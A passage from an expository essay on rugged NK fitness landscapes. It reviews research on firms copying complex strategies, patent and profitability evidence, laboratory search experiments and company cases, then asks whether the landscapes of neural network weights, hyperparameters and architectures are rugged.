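This seems to conflict with the success of the small, wrong blocks in Frenken and colleagues' simulations. But their searchers test every change on the whole design, so they can get stuck but never make the design worse. Ethiraj and Levinthal's teams each judge changes by their own results. A firm that can test the whole product cheaply can therefore divide the search much more finely than one that has to rely on each team's results.

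Modules also let firms combine each other's work. In Ethiraj and Levinthal's model, ten firms could copy whole modules from one another. Copying a random module from a generally successful firm helped only a little, because the firms soon became alike and had nothing new to copy. Comparing two firms' versions of the same module and keeping the better one produced steep early gains, and local search then added small improvements. But this requires firms to know how well each module performs, not just how well the whole performs.

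### Why complex designs are hard to copy

A firm stuck on a low peak may be able to copy a more successful rival instead of searching, but Jan Rivkin argued in *Imitation of Complex Strategies* (2000) that interdependence among the rival's choices makes it hard to copy. A copier rarely sees everything the rival does, and when choices interact strongly, a nearly correct copy can perform much worse than the original.

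Suppose the mass producer at 000 copies a flexible producer at 111. If it copies all three practices, its fitness rises from 0.60 to 0.80. If it copies only two, its fitness falls to 0.43, and if it copies only one, to 0.37. Each copied practice would have raised the loosely coupled manufacturer's fitness, so the interactions between practices make partial copying harmful here.

Copying errors become more likely as designs get larger. A firm that copies each choice correctly with 95 per cent probability gets a design of three choices entirely right 86 per cent of the time, but a design of 20 choices only 36 per cent of the time. Each error also does more damage when K is high. With 20 choices, a copier that makes one mistake loses on average a quarter of the leader's advantage over an average design if each choice depends on four others, and all of it if each depends on all the others.

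The same interactions that hinder a copier also make it harder for a leader to reproduce its own design, for example in a new factory. *From Individual to Social Imitation* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026) cites earlier research that found the leader's advantage over copiers is greatest at moderate complexity, where a firm can reproduce its own template but a rival can't work it out from outside.

Modularity weakens this protection. Pil and Cohen, management scholars at the University of Pittsburgh, propose that modular designs are easier to copy because the link between design and performance is simpler. They add that the same simplicity helps the original firm search faster and more reliably, so it may stay ahead by innovating. Whether it does depends on how fast it innovates and how fast its rivals copy.

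The protection also depends on what the copier does next. From any design with two of the three practices, the only uphill step leads to flexible production. Copying two of the leader's practices is therefore enough here, provided the firm keeps searching and survives the drop to 0.43.

In *How Much to Copy?* (2010), Felipe Csaszar and Nicolaj Siggelkow examined how many practices a firm should copy. In their simulations, copying helped by reproducing the leader's performance or by pushing the copier off its own peak and starting a new search. A firm that copies to match the leader's performance needs a leader whose design suits it, because a complete copy of a design that suits other customers will have practices that fit one another but not the copier's customers. A firm that copies to restart its search doesn't need this, since the search will correct what doesn't fit.

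### Practices distilled from many firms

Most management practices reach firms through consultants, business schools and trade associations, which look at many firms, pick out what the successful ones have in common, and publish it under a name such as lean production. Almirall and Tucci call copying these common practices social imitation and ask when it works better than copying a single firm.

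They simulated 100 firms on NK landscapes with 32 to 96 choices. Each firm climbs until it is stuck, then turns to others. In the simplest version, it copies about 30 per cent of the choices of the best of the ten firms it can observe. Alternatively, it uses a catalogue, which the model rebuilds every round from combinations of choices that at least two of the ten best firms share. Firms that adopt blindly take one candidate without testing it. Firms that test before adopting calculate how each of several candidates would change their own fitness, and adopt the best one only if it is an improvement. After adopting, a firm may make up to five repairs to its other choices.

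Firms that blindly adopted practices from the catalogue ended up with designs no better than those of firms that copied a successful peer, and blind adoption was not the best method for any of the 69 combinations of N and K. A practice that many successful firms share may still clash with the rest of an adopter's design, as the reprogrammable machines did.

Testing for local fit improved the results of copying, especially when choices interacted strongly. At the highest interdependence, firms that tested five candidates from the catalogue found best designs that scored 0.022 to 0.028 higher than those of firms that copied a peer blindly, on a scale where 0 is roughly the worst possible design and 1 the best. That gain is small, but copying itself doesn't add much on these landscapes. With 96 choices, testing nearly doubled the benefit of copying.

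Most of the gain comes from the first few candidates. With 48 choices and strong interactions, the advantage over blind copying grew as follows.

| Candidates tested | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.038 | 0.040 |

Testing more than about eight candidates adds little, and on smoother landscapes about three are enough. Inaccurate tests can still help. A signal with a correlation of 0.5 with a candidate's true value to the firm recovered about half of the possible gain, but an unrelated signal recovered almost none. A firm that ranks practices by general reputation is therefore likely to gain little from having more to choose from.

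Firms can also test parts of what an individual peer does. The table shows how often each method clearly performed best across the combinations of N and K that Almirall and Tucci tried.

| Choices | Combinations of N and K | Tested practices from the catalogue best | Tested practices from peers best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16 | 7 | 5 (31%) |
| 48 | 24 | 19 | 2 (8%) |
| 64 | 16 | 14 | 1 (6%) |
| 96 | 13 | 11 | 1 (8%) |

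In the remaining cases, blind copying won or no method was clearly ahead. Almirall and Tucci explain the drop by arguing that, as problems grow, a firm that looks at one peer runs out of candidates to test. Once duplicates are removed, the best peer offers only about three candidates, while the catalogue offers 27 to 41.

The count overstates the catalogue's lead. At the highest interdependence, testing pieces of a single peer's design improved the best design found by 0.023, 0.028 and 0.031 with 32, 48 and 64 choices, at least as much as the catalogue did. The results for 96 choices also come from fewer simulations. The case for testing is therefore much stronger than for the catalogue.

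Almirall and Tucci also found that when firms copied their best peer completely, they all became alike, and the best design any of them found was worse than with partial copying. Copying 10 to 20 per cent of a peer's choices worked best, although 30 per cent was about as good. Partial copying leaves firms in different places, and some of them climb from there to higher peaks.

Almirall and Tucci found that ten firms picked at random share even more combinations than the ten best do, so a practice shared by successful firms isn't necessarily what made them successful. To learn which practices matter, anyone compiling a catalogue of practices has to compare firms that use a practice with firms that don't, including unsuccessful ones. Business writing seldom makes this comparison, because firms rarely publicize what failed.

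Testing is also easier for the firms in the model than for real ones. It is free in the main simulations, although modest charges didn't change the result, and it predicts exactly how a candidate will perform. A real firm often has to adopt a practice to find out how well it works. If only some firms can test, the benefit goes to them. Having 10 to 25 per cent of firms test was usually enough to improve the best design found in the population, but the firms that kept adopting without testing did no better, and sometimes slightly worse.

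Copying also removes the differences it depends on. If the ten best firms all had the same design, the catalogue would contain a single entry, and a firm that already had that design would learn nothing from it. If firms copy everything that works, the whole population soon ends up on one peak, which may not be the highest, with nothing new to copy. The same limit would apply to AI agents that share their discoveries.

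## What firms, patents and laboratory experiments show

The firms that escaped low peaks by copying and dividing were all simulated, and the modellers chose both the landscapes and the rules the firms followed. *Effective Search in Rugged Performance Landscapes* (Baumann, Schmidt and Stieglitz, 2018) compares managing many interdependent choices to finding a high peak. The comparison is only useful if real searchers behave roughly like simulated ones. A simulation can show what happens when a searcher accepts only improvements, but not whether anyone searches that way. Researchers have looked for evidence in patents, industry profits, laboratory experiments and company histories.

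### Patents as a record of search

Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson made the first large test in 2001, using about 17,000 patents from May and June 1990. They treated each invention as a combination of components, represented by the subclasses the US patent office assigned to its patent. They measured an invention's usefulness by how often later patents cited it.

Nobody can see directly how strongly the components of an invention depend on one another, so they inferred it from the past. Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing (2016), in *Innovation through exaptation and its determinants*, use the same measure and set out its formula. Each subclass gets a score for how easily it combines with others:

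ease of subclass j = (number of different subclasses that have appeared with j) / (number of earlier patents in j)

The interdependence of a patent is the number of its subclasses divided by the sum of their ease scores. Suppose one subclass has appeared in 20 earlier patents alongside 40 different subclasses, so its ease is 40/20, or 2. Another has appeared in 10 patents alongside only 5 others, so its ease is 5/10, or 0.5. A patent that combines the two has an interdependence of 2/2.5, or 0.8. The interdependence would be 0.5 if both subclasses were like the first, and 2 if both were like the second.

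Fleming and Sorenson found that inventions of intermediate interdependence were the most useful. They interpreted the decline at high interdependence as Kauffman's complexity catastrophe. The NK model does predict a curve of this shape, because some interaction creates better combinations than independent parts can offer, but too much makes them hard to reach. When K = 0, the climber ends with the better of two random numbers for every choice, which gives an average fitness of about 0.67. In Kauffman and Weinberger's simulations with 96 choices, K = 8 and random wiring, climbers reached 0.71, and the average peak of a fully connected system of about that size is 0.57. But the rise from 0.67 to 0.71 is small, and other theories could also explain the same pattern.

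Ganco (2017), in *NK model as a representation of innovative search*, tested all of the NK model's predictions together against patent data, whereas earlier studies had tested one or two at a time. He found that the fit was imperfect but better than previously thought. Researchers also disagree about how inventors search. Vuculescu and colleagues note that Fleming and Sorenson found less local search and more intelligent recombination than the model assumes, while Ganco's evidence supports a model with local search.

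Flaws in the interdependence measure may partly explain the mixed results. A patent with a single subclass has no combination to measure, so researchers have to control for such patents separately. A subclass may also have a low ease score because inventors haven't tried many of the combinations that would work. An old subclass with a thousand patents and 200 partners scores 0.2, while a new one with two patents and six partners scores 3, even though the old one has been combined with far more subclasses. Finally, Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing report that the patent office classifies inventions mainly by function, so a subclass may describe what an invention does rather than one of its parts.

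Patents also leave out most failures. An inventor who combines two interdependent components and gets something useless rarely applies for a patent, so patent data contain few of the landscape's valleys. This probably makes highly interdependent combinations look more useful than they are.

The evidence on how far inventors move is easier to interpret, because it doesn't depend on measuring K. Fleming's *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search* (2001) found that new combinations of components were less useful on average than familiar ones but varied more, with more failures and more breakthroughs. Long jumps on a rugged landscape show the same pattern once a searcher's fitness is above average. Inventors often take such risks. According to Lab Manager's *The Language of Invention*, researchers at the Santa Fe Institute studied US patents back to 1790 and found that about 40 per cent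 refined an earlier invention and kept its combination of technology codes. The rest changed the combination, though changing one code out of several may still be a small step.

*Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, concludes from this kind of work that modular designs make research more predictable but tend to produce small improvements, while designs with highly interdependent parts are riskier and more likely to lead to breakthroughs. Its example of interdependence is silicon, where an impurity of ten parts in a billion can change the electrical resistance by a factor of more than 10,000. The article advises companies that need breakthroughs to learn the science behind their technology, which can serve as a map, another form of Gavetti and Levinthal's simplified picture of the landscape.

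### Profits and interdependence across industries

A second group of studies examines whether interdependence affects profits. Combining the NK model with competition leads to the prediction that profits peak when activities interact moderately, because a few firms then find a much better design than the others. When activities interact little, most firms find the best design, and competition among them removes the profit. When activities interact very strongly, hardly any firm finds a good design, so there is little value to capture.

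Michael Lenox, Scott Rockart and Arie Lewin tested in 2010 whether profitability rises and then falls as interdependence increases, using data on 3,452 firms in 109 manufacturing industries from 1988 to 1996. They measured interdependence with a 1994 survey in which research managers estimated the share of their innovations whose advantage over competitors had been protected by complexity. Firm profitability rose and then fell as predicted. Average industry profitability also rose with interdependence, but the evidence that it fell at the highest levels was too weak to rule out a straight line.

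Lee and Alnahedh (2016), in *Industries' Potential for Interdependency and Profitability*, doubted the survey because it covered only half of the 218 manufacturing industries and was taken only once, so it couldn't show change. They built a new measure from 1.93 million US patents granted between 1901 and 1996, based on how often inventions used the same pieces of knowledge together. This allowed them to study 135 industries and follow each one over time. Industries may also differ in other ways that affect profit. Silicon Valley firms, for example, have interdependent activities but also benefit from being close to one another. Comparing an industry with itself at different dates removes the effect of any such difference that stays constant.

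With the new measure, profitability peaked at moderate interdependence for industries as well as for firms, and the result held when each industry was compared with itself. This is the best statistical support for the organizational version of the model, but it is indirect. Neither study observed a firm searching or stopping at a local peak, and both measured an industry's potential for interdependence rather than how any firm's choices interact. The survey measure is also partly circular, since managers who say that complexity protects their innovations are reporting a benefit that the theory is supposed to predict.

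### People on an NK landscape

Laboratory experiments avoid the measurement problem because the experimenter sets N and K and records every move. In *Search on Rugged Landscapes*, Billinger, Stieglitz and Schumacher (2014) gave participants a combinatorial task built on the NK model and varied its complexity. Participants searched close to their current configuration after a success and gradually further away after failures. Because the distance grew gradually, this behavior differs from both pure local search and Levinthal's mixture of single changes and jumps to random forms.

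Complexity affected participants' behavior only through their results. Searches on a rugged landscape fail more often, and each failure leads people to search farther from their current position. People can therefore respond sensibly to a rugged landscape without knowing that it is rugged.

They also consistently gave up on local improvements too early. Suppose a configuration has ten neighbours, of which two are better. Someone who tries five at random and then looks elsewhere has a 22 per cent chance of missing both. Chanda's simulated searcher never makes this mistake, because it tests every neighbour once before it stops. Organizational researchers worry mostly about firms that search too narrowly, but the participants in this experiment searched too broadly. However, their failed trials didn't waste a company's money or put anyone's job at risk.

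People who change more choices at once face fewer local peaks. Vuculescu and colleagues report that participants in several experiments changed about 2.5 choices at a time on average. On a landscape with ten choices and unrelated fitness values, a searcher who changes one choice at a time faces about 93 local peaks. A searcher who can change up to three has 175 neighbours and, by the rank argument, faces only about 6 peaks. Most people won't try anything like 175 configurations, so they will rarely know when they are on one of these peaks. They are more likely to stop because they lose patience or use up their trials than because no neighbour is better.

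People also use a problem's structure, which a simple climber ignores. Vuculescu (2017), in *Searching far away from the lamp-post*, gave participants a hierarchical problem and found that as they learned about it, they began to make moves based on a model of how it worked, in addition to local steps and random jumps. Such a model can help a lot with this problem, known as H-XOR. In a version with eight choices, each pair of neighbouring choices scores if the two differ, so 01 and 10 are good pairs. Each group of four scores if it consists of two opposite good pairs, and the whole string scores if its two halves are good and opposite. Any string made up of good pairs is a local peak for someone who changes one choice at a time, because any one change breaks a pair. There are 16 such peaks and only two are the best possible, so a climber who starts at random and takes random improving steps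 reaches one of the best with probability 1/8.

Now suppose the searcher can also flip every choice in a pair or in a group of four. The string 01 01 01 01 is a local peak for single changes, but flipping the second pair gives 01 10 01 01. Flipping the fourth pair then gives 01 10 01 10, and flipping the second half gives 01 10 10 01, which is one of the two best strings. Each step improves the score, and with these moves no inferior peaks remain. Vuculescu and colleagues built a search program from the moves that human participants had made on this problem. The landscape was much smoother for that program than for one that changed one choice at a time.

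The number of choices a searcher changes at once isn't enough to tell how hard the search will be. Vuculescu and colleagues give the example of a searcher who always changes exactly two choices, each coded 0 or 1. This searcher can never go from an even number of 1s to an odd number, so half of all configurations are out of reach, whatever their fitness.

The most recent experiment uses a simpler landscape, in which neighbouring options have similar payoffs. In *Space Exploration*, Malladi, Martínez-Marquina and Morozov (2026) worked out how a rational searcher should behave there and gave participants a simple description of the correlations between payoffs. Participants largely followed the model and adjusted their search to the strength of the correlations. This seems to conflict with the finding that complexity had no direct effect on behaviour. One explanation is that people use knowledge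 of the terrain when someone gives it to them in a usable form, but find it hard to infer from a series of successes and failures, as managers usually must.

Where people end up also depends on where they start. Gurney (2019) gave participants a task with two dials, each with settings from A to X, which makes 576 combinations. Participants could test as many as they liked and see their full history, yet they anchored on the first value they submitted. This looks like Levinthal's result that an organization's founding form persists, but the cause may differ. A simulated organization stays near its starting point because every change available to it lowers its performance, while a person may stay out of habit even when an available change would improve the outcome.

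*Cognitive microfoundations of search* criticizes simulation studies for assuming that all individuals search in the same way and respond only to feedback on their performance. Firms also learn from their failures, whereas the standard NK searcher learns nothing from a failed trial except to stay where it is. Cefis, Leoncini and Marengo (2024) used the NK model to derive the hypothesis that technological complexity determines whether a firm should abandon a failed innovation project or build on it. They tested this on ten waves of an innovation survey of Dutch firms, from 1996 to 2014, and found that the forms of learning open to a firm were fundamental to its response.

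### Liz Claiborne and Vanguard

Unlike the statistics, company histories show which choices depended on one another and what happened when managers changed one of them. The best-known example is Nicolaj Siggelkow's 2001 study of the American clothing company Liz Claiborne.

The company was founded in 1976 and sold clothes to the growing number of women in professional jobs. Its choices fitted together closely. It designed collections of separates that customers could mix and match, so it wanted department stores to display each collection together. It made the clothes overseas, which was cheap but slow, so it took orders well ahead of the season and didn't let stores reorder. This combination worked extremely well for more than a decade.

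By the early 1990s, department stores were short of money, so they wanted to hold less stock and reorder whatever sold. Liz Claiborne began to accept reorders but kept its slow production, so it had to hold the stock that the stores no longer held. Profits fell. New managers later changed design, production and distribution together, and the company recovered.

The three-choice manufacturer had the same problem when it bought reprogrammable machines and changed nothing else. Siggelkow also distinguished two kinds of outside change, and the model makes the distinction precise. Some changes break the fit between a firm's choices, so managers notice that something no longer works. Others leave the choices consistent with one another but make the whole combination less valuable, as when the mass producer's fitness in the earlier example dropped from 0.80 to 0.60 while its design remained a local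 peak. Siggelkow argued that the second kind is harder for managers because every practice they examine still suits the others.

Siggelkow's 2002 study traced how the investment company Vanguard built up a set of mutually supporting choices over more than twenty years. Vanguard's funds own the company, which gives it a reason to keep costs low. It sells directly to investors without commission and became known for index funds, which are cheap to run. Managers strengthened some central choices with supporting ones, added new central choices, and occasionally removed one. Most additions fitted what was already there, so the process resembles a long uphill climb. The fit among these choices had not become a handicap in the period he studied, so the case is evidence of how firms reach a peak, not of how they get trapped.

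Both are single cases, and researchers tend to pick companies with striking histories. Nobody knows how Liz Claiborne would have done if it had changed everything in 1990, or how many clothing companies changed one practice at a time without trouble. The cases show that choices can interact as the model describes and that partial change can hurt a company, but they are weak evidence of how common this is.

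### Random interactions and structured ones

Critics of the model have focused on its assumptions, starting with the random fitness tables. Valente argues in *Pseudo-NK* that the NK model has unnecessary limitations because its inventors built it for biology, and that other implementations could remove them while keeping its core. Real interactions follow a pattern in which some choices affect almost everything and others almost nothing.

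The pattern of interactions can matter as much as K. If 12 choices each depend on three others and form three separate modules of four, each module has 16/5 peaks on average, and the whole landscape has about 33. Suppose instead that four central choices depend only on one another, and each of the remaining eight depends on three of the central ones. N and K are unchanged, but once the central choices are set, every other choice has a single best option, so the landscape has at most 16 peaks, one for each setting of the central choices. In *Patterned Interactions in Complex Systems* (2007), Rivkin and Siggelkow found that changing the pattern alone can alter the number of local peaks more than tenfold.

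The sign of the interactions matters too. Hazhir Rahmandad proposed a variant in 2019 that, as Vuculescu and colleagues describe it, writes fitness as a polynomial, so that the modeller can choose the sign and size of each interaction. The manufacturer's fitness table takes a simple form when written this way. If x is 1 for each flexible practice the firm has adopted and 0 otherwise, its fitness is approximately

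F = 0.60 − 0.23(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + 0.30(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃)

Each practice subtracts 0.23 on its own, and each pair of practices adds 0.30. Economists call such practices complements. Reversing all the signs after the first term makes the practices substitutes, which are useful alone but less useful alongside the others.

| Practices adopted | Fitness if complements | Fitness if substitutes |
|---|---|---|
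| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The complements produce two peaks, one of them inferior. The substitutes produce three, because adopting any one practice alone is a peak, but all three are equally good. Only the complements can trap a firm on an inferior peak, even though the interactions have the same strength and number in both cases.

Defenders of the model can reply that random tables are only a default, which researchers can replace. Frenken and colleagues built modules into their landscapes, as did Ethiraj and Levinthal. With any of these changes, interactions can still create inferior peaks where one-step improvement stops. But estimates of how many peaks a real firm faces, or how far below the best design it is likely to stop, would change, because they depend on a pattern that the standard model fills in at random.

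### Options nobody has listed

The NK model also fixes its list of choices at the start. In 2014 Teppo Felin, Stuart Kauffman, Roger Koppl and Giuseppe Longo argued that this misses the most important part of economic change, because nobody can list in advance all the ways people might use a thing. Kauffman invented the model, which gives the objection some weight.

Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing discuss the magnetron as an example. Its German inventor received a US patent for this radar component in 1938, in a class for electric lamps and discharge devices. Spencer, an engineer at an American military contractor, later noticed that a magnetron had melted a candy bar in his pocket. His 1950 patent for a method of treating food led to the microwave oven. A landscape of radar designs drawn up in 1938 would not have included cooking, and improving the magnetron as a radar component, however thoroughly,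 would not have led to cooking either.

New uses of a technology leave traces that researchers can count afterwards. Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing measure a patent's potential for new uses by the share of its later citations that come from other technological classes. This makes it possible to study when new uses arise, though it doesn't answer the claim that nobody could have listed them beforehand.

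A second reply is that a new option doesn't necessarily free a stuck firm. On a landscape with ten choices and unrelated fitness values, a peak is fitter than its ten neighbours. An eleventh choice adds one neighbour, and the peak remains a peak with probability 11/12. With ten new choices, it would still be a peak about half the time. Managers who look for new options because they are stuck may escape more often, since they don't draw at random. The objection is strongest against claims that a firm has exhausted what is possible, because a local peak is a peak only among the options someone has thought of.

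### Judging a design, and measuring K

In the basic model, a searcher learns the exact fitness of any neighbour without risk or delay. Firms usually have to adopt a change to see what it does, and the results may take years and depend on many other things. Imperfect evaluation matters less than one might expect. In Levinthal and Posen's simulations, blind adopters did as well on average as careful testers, and in those of Marengo and colleagues, measurement errors even took the place of deliberate exploration. The main drawbacks of imperfect evaluation are that the search takes longer and that a firm may fail before it ends. The laboratory experiments measure neither, because participants get quick and reliable feedback.

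The hardest practical problem is measuring K in a particular firm. Lee and Alnahedh call interdependence a latent construct, which researchers have to infer indirectly. With 20 choices there are 380 possible dependencies of one choice on another, and a researcher would have to ask managers about each. Engineers use a similar method, the design structure matrix, a grid that marks which parts of a product depend on which. The grid shows the number and arrangement of interactions, but usually not whether they help or hurt. It also depends on how finely the engineers divide the product. Likewise, treating the sales force as five choices instead of one changes both N and K, even though the firm is the same.

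A firm can find out whether it is on a local peak without knowing K, by testing each change to a single choice. But with 20 choices, a firm that can run one proper trial each quarter will need five years, and by then market changes may have made the first results out of date.

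## Is the space of AI designs rugged?

A firm that tests one change a quarter needs years to find out whether it is on a local peak. AI researchers can test some kinds of change automatically in minutes, so they have mapped a few small design spaces completely. Comparing these maps with the NK model requires defining the choices, what counts as a single step, and which score serves as fitness.

The score is the hardest of the three to settle. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines self-improvement relative to an evaluator, which is anything that assigns a quality to a candidate, such as a proof checker, a test suite, another model acting as judge, or a human. A different evaluator gives the same designs different scores and so produces a different landscape. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from formal verifiers (strongest) to a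 system's assessment of itself (weakest), and observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the evaluator is stronger.

Choices and steps depend on which part of the system changes.

| Level | Choices | One step | Score | Cost of one test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers inside a neural network | A small change to all of them at once | Error on training data | A fraction of a second for a small network |
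| Settings and architecture | Learning rate, number of layers, type of connection | A change to one of them | Error on new data after training | A training run |
| Code | The text of a program or of its instructions | Any edit that someone or something proposes | Results on test tasks | Running the program on those tasks |

The levels are nested. An architecture's score is the error its network reaches after training, so testing an architecture includes a full climb at the level of the weights. The levels also differ in size. One language model described below has 33 million weights, but the researchers who tuned it varied only six settings.

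### Weights

Training adjusts the weights to reduce an error called the loss, so good designs lie in valleys and the equivalent of a local peak is a local minimum. A computer can calculate the slope of the loss with respect to every weight in one pass. A firm that changes one practice at a time learns about one neighbour per trial, while a training step uses information about millions of directions.

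The number of interactions is a poor guide to ruggedness when each step can be small. In a neural network, the effect of one weight depends on nearly all the others, so K is close to N − 1. The NK model's formula for the correlation between neighbours, 1 − (K + 1)/N, then gives about zero, which would make step-by-step search hopeless. But the formula assumes that any change draws new random contributions to fitness. A network's output changes smoothly with its weights, so a slightly altered network performs almost as well as the original.

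A smooth landscape can still have many local minima. Training slows down where the slope is zero in every direction, but such a critical point is a local minimum only if the loss curves upwards in all directions. If the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, the point is a saddle, and training can still reduce the loss. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, about one critical point in a thousand would be a minimum with 10 weights, and about one in 10^30 with 100 weights.

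The directions in a real network aren't independent coin tosses, but Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued in 2014 that the conclusion still holds. *Strong convexity-guided hyper-parameter optimization for flatter losses* (2024) summarizes their result as saddle points being exponentially more likely than local minima, and traces the argument to Bray and Dean's 2007 work on random surfaces. In that theory, critical points with a high loss nearly always have some downward direction, so the minima that exist tend to have a low loss. Kauffman and Levin's rank argument has the same logic. With 1,000 neighbours, a configuration at the 99th percentile has about a one in 23,000 chance of being a peak, and worse configurations have almost none.

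Minima can be numerous even when saddles are more common. On Kauffman and Levin's uncorrelated landscapes, only one configuration in N + 1 is a peak, but there are still astronomically many peaks. Training is helped by the rarity of bad minima and the search's tendency to move away from the remaining obstacles. The 2024 paper also cites results that saddle points repel gradient descent, the standard method of following the slope, and that its usual noisy version, which estimates the slope from a random sample of the data, escapes narrow minima exponentially fast.

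In 2018 two groups, led by Timur Garipov and Felix Draxler, trained the same network several times from different random starting weights. Both found that the resulting solutions are often connected by curved paths along which the loss stays low almost all the way. On a straight line between two solutions the loss rises steeply, so looking only at that line would suggest a barrier between two valleys.

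Part of the apparent barrier comes from how researchers label a network's units. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's behaviour. A single layer of 10 units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so every solution has millions of exact copies, and two training runs will almost certainly end near different ones. Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues showed in 2022 that for some sufficiently wide image classifiers, reordering one network's units to match the other's removes the barrier on the straight line as well. Counting separate minima would therefore greatly exaggerate how rugged this landscape is.

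Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers much smaller than today's language models, though the success of large-scale training is consistent with it. Poor local minima don't seem to be the main obstacle to finding good weights. But training only finds good weights for the design it is given. It can't add a layer or change its own learning rate, so whether the space of designs is rugged is a separate question.

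### Settings

Before training a network, engineers choose its hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the weights. Developers of tuning software have generally assumed that the landscape of performance across these settings is difficult to search. Pushak and Hoos (2022), in *AutoML Loss Landscapes*, tested this assumption on eight machine-learning problems for which every combination on a grid of settings had been scored.

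Pushak and Hoos's test works outward from the best configuration to check whether every other configuration has a path to it, made of single steps, on which the loss never rises. Because training results vary from run to run, they let each loss take any value within its confidence interval. They then shuffled the losses at random to check that the test could detect ruggedness, and it did.

They could apply the full test to seven of the eight landscapes and found no sign of a second peak in five. The other two came from a small neural network with nine settings and 62,208 configurations. On one, 3 configurations had no such path to the best one, and on the other, 41 had none. Those 41 formed 18 valleys, with a typical depth of only about 2 per cent of the range of losses on the landscape. If the scores had been unrelated, there would be at least about 3,900 peaks by the rank argument, since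 no configuration has more than 15 neighbours.

One of the clearest exceptions was a measurement error. For XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, the test tried three values of one setting, and the middle value appeared to perform far worse than the other two. Four of the five runs at that value had exceeded a time limit, and the software had recorded them as total failures. When Pushak and Hoos reran the test with 21 values, the barrier disappeared.

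Pushak and Hoos also tried a deliberately naive search. It starts from the worst configuration and goes through the settings once in random order, trying every value of each one while holding the rest fixed and keeping the best. It tests 27 of the 413,343 configurations in the XGBoost grid. In all 537,100 orders they tried on that grid, it ended at a configuration statistically tied with the best. On the other problems it succeeded in every possible order, except for one of the six orders on the problem for which they had no measure of noise.

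Two features of the experiment made success easier. Results counted as tied if their confidence intervals overlapped, and ten of XGBoost's eleven settings had only three possible values, which leaves little room for peaks. But *On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models* (Huang and Li, 2023) reached a similar conclusion from more than 1,500 landscapes, covering six types of model, 63 datasets and 11 million configurations. Many landscapes had a single peak, and others had up to a few dozen, mostly with small basins of attraction. Changing a setting often made almost no difference, especially near the best configuration.

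Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, extended the evidence to a small language model, Llama 33M, as well as a text classifier and an image classifier. They trained 1,024 versions of each with randomly chosen settings. Their theory is that the loss near the best settings forms a bowl, apart from random noise. If so, the probability that a random trial lands within a distance ε of the best possible loss is

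P ∝ ε^(d/2)

where d is the number of settings that really matter. The scores matched this prediction for the best 44 per cent of trials with the language model, 57 per cent with the text classifier and 34 per cent with the image classifier.

The formula also explains why tuning slows down even on a landscape with no local peaks to trap the search. To halve the remaining gap, random search needs 2^(d/2) times as many trials: twice as many if two settings matter, four times as many if four do, and 16 times as many if eight do. A developer could easily mistake this slowdown for being stuck on a local peak.

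Two equally deep bowls would produce the same distribution of scores as one, so a good fit to the bowl formula doesn't prove that there is only one bowl. The result is stronger evidence against a jagged landscape near the best settings than against several good regions. Lourie and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who found fractal-like structure at the boundary between settings where training succeeds and settings where it breaks down. An engineer who pushes the learning rate as high as possible works close to that boundary.

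In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, *ARLBench* (2024) reports that some slices of the landscape have several peaks, contrary to the pattern that Pushak and Hoos found. This matters for language models because developers now train them with reinforcement learning too, although ARLBench covers much smaller systems. For configurable software in general, *Evaluating Useful Surrogate Models for Configuration Tuning Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites studies in which automatic tuners easily get stuck on local peaks. The favorable results for machine-learning settings may therefore not carry over to the ordinary software around a model.

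### Architectures

Changing a network's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, is a more discrete step than slightly adjusting a learning rate. Pushak and Hoos describe a study by Rodrigues and colleagues that compared three kinds of change to image networks. Changes to the training procedure gave the smoothest landscape, and changes to the network's layout gave the most rugged. Huang and Li also found considerably more peaks among architectures than among settings.

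*Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search* (White, Nolen and Savani, 2020) counted the local peaks in NASBench-201, a public table of results for small image networks. Each design has six connections with five options apiece, which makes 5^6 = 15,625 designs. Other researchers had already trained each one three times. White and colleagues ran a hill climb from every design, moving to the best neighbour at each step.

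| Score used | Local peaks | Climbs that reach the best design |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three training runs | 21 | 47.4% |
| One training run | 55 | 6.7% |
| Random numbers | 616 | 0.7% |

The last row directly checks Kauffman and Levin's argument. Each design has 6 × 4 = 24 neighbours, so the expected number of peaks is 15,625/25 = 625. The real landscape has about a thirtieth as many.

A climb on the averaged scores takes about five rounds, so it tests at most about 130 designs. A random sample of 130 designs would include the best one less than 1 per cent of the time. With three climbs from random starting points, the chance that at least one reaches the best design is 85 per cent on the averaged scores, compared with 19 per cent when each score comes from a single training run.

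The first two rows describe the same designs, so the 34 extra peaks come from noise in the measurements. A mediocre design with a lucky score can look better than all its neighbours, and a climber that trusts the score will stop there. In the simulations by Levinthal and Posen and by Marengo and colleagues, errors of judgement did little harm or even helped, because a searcher moved on after a mistake. Here the climber stays stuck because the table gives a lucky design the same score every time.

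The noise between training runs is small, but so are the improvements developers look for. When Lourie and colleagues retrained the same image classifier 128 times with each of several settings, the error rate under the better settings had a standard deviation of about 0.12 percentage points. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 0.1 points, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, would require about 23 training runs of each design. A developer who trains each design only once will reject many real improvements and accept some worthless changes.

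White and colleagues also ran searches limited to 300 evaluations on two larger tables. After they reduced the noise, simple hill climbing beat the more elaborate methods they compared it with. The larger table covers about 10^18 designs, far too many to train, so its scores are predictions from a statistical model fitted to a sample. The model may smooth away some real peaks.

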